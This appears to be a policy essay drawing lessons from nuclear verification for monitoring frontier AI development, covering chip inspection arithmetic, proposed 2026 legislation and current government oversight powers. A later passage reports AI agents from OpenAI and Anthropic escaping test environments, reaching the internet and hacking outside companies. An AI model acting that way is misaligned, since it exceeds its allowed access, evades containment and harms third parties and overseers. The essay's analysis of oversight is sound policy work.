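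Van der Vink and Paine would say that even this overstates the role of detection, because people mainly used verification to argue for positions they already held. The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit supports them. After the Joint Verification Experiment removed the technical objection, the administration that had raised it was no keener on a comprehensive ban. Some supporters of a ban were no more open to evidence. Khrushchev declared in 1959 that all tests could be policed, when nobody could yet tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake.

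But not everyone had decided, and when a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, a few doubtful senators can determine the outcome. The Senate twice failed to approve the threshold treaty, then approved it unnanimously once the measurement problem had been solved. Some senators may have been sincerely worried about measurement and others may have been using it as an excuse, but better evidence helped the treaty in either case.

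The third possibility is that research on detection allowed leaders to act on a political change that it had not caused. This fits the dates best, because it explains why little happened for 25 years after seismology became good enough, and why the treaty then took less than three years to negotiate. It also fits the failure to agree on a comprehensive ban in 1963. Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted one, and the Cuban missile crisis had given them a reason to compromise, but the research that would have narrowed their disagreement over inspections was only just appearing. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, went to Moscow with instructions to try for a comprehensive ban first. His delegation's one seismologist, Frank Press, asked to meet Soviet colleagues and was told that none were available. The Americans gave up on a comprehensive ban within days.

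One success and one near miss are weak evidence that detection made the test bans possible, and the Senate might have rejected a comprehensive treaty in 1963 whatever the seismologists said. In the late 1970s, talks on a comprehensive ban produced no treaty, even though President Carter wanted one, monitoring was good, and the Group of Scientific Experts had produced its first design.

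## Building AI detection before there is an agreement

Research on detecting nuclear tests took decades, while the political openings for a ban lasted only a few years. If AI follows the same pattern, researchers will have to do most of the work on detection before governments agree on any rules. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) tried to identify what that work should include. He did most of the research for the paper as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team.

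### Three verification systems and their records

Baker compares the systems that states built for three kinds of nuclear treaty.

| Treaties | How monitors check | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | States declare their nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the accounts. Newer agreements also let inspectors look for undeclared sites. | Older agreements missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The newer ones have no known major failure. |
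| American and Soviet or Russian missile limits | Satellites at first, later also exchanges of data and 10 to 28 inspections a year | One accusation of serious secret cheating under the treaties with inspections, against Russia |
| Test bans | Distant sensors | The CTBT's network detected all six North Korean tests. In 1979, before it existed, there was a suspected test that nobody has fully explained. |

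The strongest system in each group has no known major failure, but few states have tried to cheat these systems. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under the newer IAEA agreements. Inspectors found uranium particles at three suspected sites there, but Iran did not cooperate enough for them to learn what had happened. The test-ban record has also become less clear since Baker wrote, because the United States has accused China of a secret test.

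The failures are more instructive. Under its older agreements, the IAEA concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Other countries discovered how far the programme had got only after defeating Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Baker collects several explanations for this gap from experts, who cite little evidence for them: negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought few states could manage the whole process of making nuclear material without help, believed states would refuse more intrusive inspections, and had no good way to find hidden plants anyway.

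The scale of chip smuggling already suggests that someone might be able to hide enough chips to matter. Negotiators of an AI agreement could still easily make the same assumptions about hidden data centres, monitoring the large declared sites well, leaving the rest to intelligence agencies, and assuming that nobody could hide that many chips.

### Baker's two preparations

Baker concludes that three of the pressures that shaped nuclear verification are likely to cause the most trouble for AI verification: fear of exposing secrets, direct costs, and the lack of legal authority and precedent. The study covers only AI training on large numbers of specialised chips, verified through features built into those chips. Within those limits, Baker argues that two preparations would reduce each difficulty to one that some nuclear verification system has already overcome.

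1. Develop private, secure and affordable ways for inspectors to check hardware. States have accepted inspectors close to their secrets when precautions were good enough. Under the New START treaty of 2010, for example, the inspected side opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.
2. Set up a limited verification system that governments can expand quickly. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors. Over the 1960s they grew to cover all declared nuclear facilities in a state, and in the 1990s many states also agreed to let the IAEA look for undeclared ones.

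The first system's legal powers affect how quickly it can grow. After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA found that its existing agreements already allowed some measures it had not been using, such as taking environmental samples, and it could start those at once. Broader access to sites required each country to ratify a new agreement, which took years longer, and some countries still have not done so. A first AI agreement could avoid such delays by letting a majority of members approve new instruments or lower a compute threshold without another round of ratification.

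Baker calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine to catch a state that had secretly moved some of its chips. The arithmetic is the same as for random checks of logged work. If *M* chips are missing from a declared stock of *N*, inspectors need log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*) checks to have a probability *p* of finding at least one missing chip.

Baker deliberately assumes a very large stock of 2.5 billion chips and a violation that needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. A 90 percent chance of detection then requires between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year. Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors already examine about 140,000 items and 25,000 seals annually. With a more realistic stock of 4 million chips, inspectors would need only about 1,740 checks for the same chance of noticing that 5,300 were missing. They would still miss smuggled chips that had never been on the list.

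The interruptions would also be affordable. Baker estimates that nuclear inspections cost about 0.002 percent of world output in lost production. The figure for AI would be about 0.006 percent even if AI chips produced everything in the world economy. These estimates are very rough and leave out the cost of making chips that inspectors can check.

The argument's main weakness is that it treats each difficulty separately. Nearly every state let the IAEA inspect its civilian reactors, and the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were, but they did so under different agreements with different members. An AI agreement might have to overcome commercial secrecy, military secrecy and the lack of precedent at once, and no nuclear system proves that governments would accept that combination.

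### What has changed since 2023

Baker's later work relies less on the chip itself. In their 2025 report, Baker and colleagues treat features built into chips as only one of six layers of verification, and one with severe security problems, since one side may not trust the other's suppliers. Engineers could instead fit some versions of network taps and power sensors to chips already in use, so governments have more ways to begin than the 2023 study considered.

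The first preparation is far from complete. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. Later experiments support the basic idea that monitors can recognise training from physical signals, but they were run only on small numbers of chips or in simulations.

Nuclear verification also seems a less reassuring standard now that AI is advancing faster. The IAEA often takes a long time to resolve doubts about undeclared facilities. In 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had accepted the newer agreements. A delay of a year or more may be tolerable when a state needs years to build a weapon, but a large cluster could finish a forbidden training run in weeks.

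### What researchers are building

Baker and colleagues say that the field needs money for research, pilot programmes, and tests in which people try to defeat the equipment. One company, Amodo, is now building a pilot system that checks declared work by repeating it. Another, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed that a government-funded team attacks.

Amodo dates the start of the field to a paper that researchers from companies, universities and think tanks published in 2020, a month before OpenAI released GPT-3. Amodo says engineers now need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can check several kinds of rule but others work for only one. A government could name those claims without spending much or committing to a treaty. If it doesn't, engineers may perfect a way to prove that chips are only running finished models and then find that negotiators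 want to limit something else.

Amodo does not give a budget for either project. Baker and colleagues name government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the American defence research agency whose predecessor ran Project Vela, as possible funders for the field. The lowest estimate in the UN board's discussion for building verification into hardware was tens of millions of dollars. The CTBT's organisation spent about $100 million on verification in 2020, so even several times the hardware estimate would be modest by nuclear standards.

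The AI verification effort is much smaller than the nuclear programmes were and has less time. The Berkner Panel recommended $18 million a year for seismology in 1959, and the Group of Scientific Experts had 20 years to develop its design. Tim Fist counts fewer than 50 people doing the engineering for AI verification, and the Oxford Martin report suggests they may need another five years.

People who have worked on nuclear verification could save those working on AI verification some time. Panda and McKeon propose an expert exchange on verification and argue that the AI and nuclear communities need to talk to each other more. They advise assembling technical advisers and preparing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. They think AI researchers are doing badly needed work but may struggle to turn it into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions, and that nuclear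 experience can help with this.

There is already some contact between the nuclear and AI fields. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports on a March workshop that discussed how to apply the lessons of the nuclear age to AI. In *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy describes a week that the first cohort of a training programme in AI and nuclear policy spent in the San Francisco Bay Area, and calls for nuclear policymakers and AI developers to learn more about each other's fields.

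These meetings help people learn about each other's work, but in the Group of Scientific Experts, scientists from rival states also designed and tested a system together. The closest equivalent for AI is a dialogue between American and Chinese security experts whose work helps inform official talks. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), they want both governments to plan for cases in which AI disrupts the systems that control nuclear weapons or starts a cyberattack. Leaders might then have only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. Such crisis planning does not require either country to measure the other's AI development. A joint trial of power meters on a few unimportant data centres would be closer to what the group did.

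### The demand for tools to slow AI down

People inside the AI industry are now asking for such tools. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are requesting the ability to slow down, which people can support without agreeing that it is time to use it. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatories in its title, while *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (MLex, 2026) puts it above 1,200.

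OpenAI took roughly that position. In a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools.

Some company leaders went further in the autumn. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. At the end of September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

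On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them in more detail. Each principle would require monitors to find out something different.

| Proposal | What monitors would have to find out |
|---|---|
| Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents | which training runs, internal uses and incidents there have been |
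| Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and the government can block a release or a training run | what the model can do |
| Evaluators work inside each company with access much like an employee's | whether its safety practices match its public account of them |
| A much more capable model may not help to improve its successors until a waiting period has passed | whether anyone is using it for that work during the wait |
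| The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry | how quickly each company's models are improving, on a common measure |

The waiting period is probably the hardest to check. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days. On the recent trend, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months, so a company that secretly skipped a 90-day wait could gain a noticeable lead. To catch this, monitors would have to know what people inside the company were asking the model to do. Evaluators with access to internal records might be able to find that out, but they could not learn it from a power meter.

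Anthropic has adopted some of the plan voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting the model do research on improving its successors, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Without them, outsiders would have to trust Anthropic's word on both steps.

Amodei argues that a pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The plan would slow American companies by law, and hold China back by blocking its access to advanced chips, foreign data centres and stolen model weights. It doesn't require verifying Chinese restraint as long as the American lead is large enough to give up part of it. If that lead disappeared, justifying a slowdown would require some way to know what China was doing.

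David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from smaller competitors. He argues that the biggest developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Rules that apply only above a high compute threshold would spare most of those businesses. But if the government lowered the threshold as algorithms improved, the rules would reach more small developers and the objection would become stronger. VandeHei and Allen also report safety advocates' reply that small models carry their own risks, especially when anyone can download and modify them.

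Other critics distrust the AI companies calling for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since a single company that defects could put the public at risk. Both arguments support using monitors who do not depend on the companies for money or information.

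Congress has not acted yet. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen report no new laws and no real enforcement. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

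### What governments can already see

Governments have some access to advanced models without new laws or a treaty. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that month that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

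The American arrangement is less formal. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, and Fortune (2026) describes the administration as restricting and releasing models with few rules and little transparency.

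These powers help officials test a model they know exists, but are much less useful for discovering one that a company has not mentioned. Thirty days before release may also be late, because a company can use a model internally for months first. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that some of its unreleased models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but the cryptographers who learned of it through Anthropic's disclosure were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

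Governments depend on companies in the same way when something goes wrong. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

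The Commission asked its questions after the companies made their disclosures. In test-ban terms, it has the right to send inspectors but no seismographs to help it decide where. Some lawyers also argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, which would put even the right to inspect in doubt.

A company that has been hacked may notice the intrusion itself, which gives the authorities a source of evidence that the AI developer does not control. It is harder to tell whether an AI agent carried out the attack and, if so, whose agent it was. A government could make this easier by requiring developers to keep secure logs of their agents' activity and by giving victims a place to report suspicious attacks.

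Employees are another independent source. In late November Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. VandeHei and Allen write that Amodei's essay confirmed some of this reporting. Outsiders learned about unreleased models from people who worked with them, much as whistleblower programmes are meant to work. But journalists cannot publish everything they hear, and an official channel could protect the employees better.

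If the first companies to disclose an escape face investigations and fines, others may keep quiet. Regulators can reduce this risk by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. That works only if a company believes someone else might reveal what happened, so even a system of voluntary disclosure needs some independent detection.

The European and American arrangements have gaps, but they resemble the limited first system that Baker recommended. Officials are gaining experience with confidential information and disputed results while the stakes are lower than they would be under a treaty. Whether the system can grow depends on its legal basis. The Commission has legal powers, whereas the American government relies on companies' cooperation and on export controls, which Congress did not design to assess AI safety.

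### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Ankit Panda also criticized the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay with Chris LaRoche. Panda and McKeon also call the comparison troubled, but they think verification is one of the areas where it offers useful guidance. Someone can reject the idea that AI is a weapon like the bomb and still learn from how states checked whether others kept their promises.

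Private companies build the most advanced AI, whereas states build nuclear weapons. This is a common objection to the analogy, but Baker counts private ownership as a similarity because nuclear inspectors also visit commercial plants. Early in the negotiations over those inspections, some countries without nuclear weapons feared that their industries would be put at a disadvantage, and the nuclear powers helped to calm them by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. The United States could similarly subject its own AI companies to whatever monitoring it asked of other countries. Private ownership makes domestic monitoring easier, since a government can compel a company to cooperate, but it makes an international agreement harder because each company fears its commercial rivals as well as foreign spies.

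AI also spreads faster than nuclear technology. Enriching uranium releases distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI. But a few companies make almost all of the most advanced chips, while uranium and the plants that process it are spread among many countries. Monitors therefore have a better chance of controlling the equipment for a large training run than nuclear inspectors have of controlling uranium, but a worse chance of finding the product afterwards. This is a good reason to concentrate on monitoring before a model exists, although that doesn't help with models whose weights are already public.

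Commercial uses cause more difficulty. A treaty can restrict plutonium without affecting most businesses, but companies of every kind use AI. Baker and colleagues therefore limit verification to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which few organisations carry out. This exempts most users from the rules, but inspectors may still enter buildings where those users' work is running, because a cloud company may run it on the same chips.

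Another difference is that the nuclear powers had all seen what their weapons could do, whereas people still disagree about what AI might do. In 2023, when some of the risks were more speculative, Baker listed this among the main differences. Since then the heads of several leading companies have called for limits, but according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*, Trump sees a greater danger in tighter rules that could give China an advantage.

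Baker and colleagues reply that opinion could change quickly after a terrorist attack that used AI, a narrowly avoided disaster, or experiments with very clear results. They cite how quickly governments cooperated after the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme had a similar effect on the IAEA. These examples support preparing early, because governments in a hurry will use whatever is available. They give less reason to think anyone can be persuaded before such an event. This year, AI agents escaped from their test environments and hacked other companies, and the main result so far has been a voluntary accord.

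Mark Daley raises the most serious objection, that superintelligence could give one country a lasting monopoly. A nuclear power that tested one more warhead did not expect to dominate its rivals for good. But a government that believes the first country to build superintelligence will dominate for good has little reason to stop, and it may treat every monitoring proposal as a trick to slow it down. Better detection can't remove that motive. Amodei's plan shows how strong it is, since even a leading advocate of slowing down wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China.

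The best reply is that the winner might not be able to control what it had built. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, wrote on 30 November that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Leaders who believed this would have a reason to accept limits, because they would see either country's success as a danger to both. Otherwise, they would see restraint as surrender. Research on how advanced models behave might change some minds, so evaluations could matter as much to an agreement as the instruments used to enforce it.

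Until more leaders are convinced, governments can cooperate on problems that neither side wants. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Officials who used the hotline would practise judging each other's explanations and learn what other evidence they would want, although the hotline itself would not verify anything.

### How monitoring tools could be misused

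Equipment that checks what chips are running could also help a government spy on companies, journalists or political opponents, whereas a seismograph can do little harm to the people who live near it. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. They are also wary of using better lie detectors in interviews, because governments could abuse them elsewhere.

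The main protection against abuse is a narrow scope. If monitors look only at projects with thousands of chips, they have no reason to examine a laptop or a small company's server. Methods that confirm compliance without revealing the underlying data would limit what officials could misuse, and both sides would inspect the network taps and sensors before installation. But a government can widen the scope later, especially if the founders gave the system flexible powers. Baker's second preparation therefore increases the risk of abuse, though it also makes the system easier to improve. As a compromise, members could update the instruments and thresholds by majority vote, but using the system for another purpose would require new legislation.

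Some verification equipment may also help a government loosen export restrictions. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If chipmakers could show how customers were using the chips, the government might replace some bans with conditions. American companies would earn more, and monitors would gain experience with the equipment before any treaty depended on it. Customers would have to accept that a foreign government could watch part of what they did.

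Equipment that can switch chips off is riskier still. A government that controlled it could disable a rival's data centres in a crisis, or threaten to. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. That would make abuse harder, but it would also let a violator or its allies delay the response, as the veto Soviet delegates wanted in 1958 would have done. If a training run had to be stopped within hours, there would be no time to get every member's approval.
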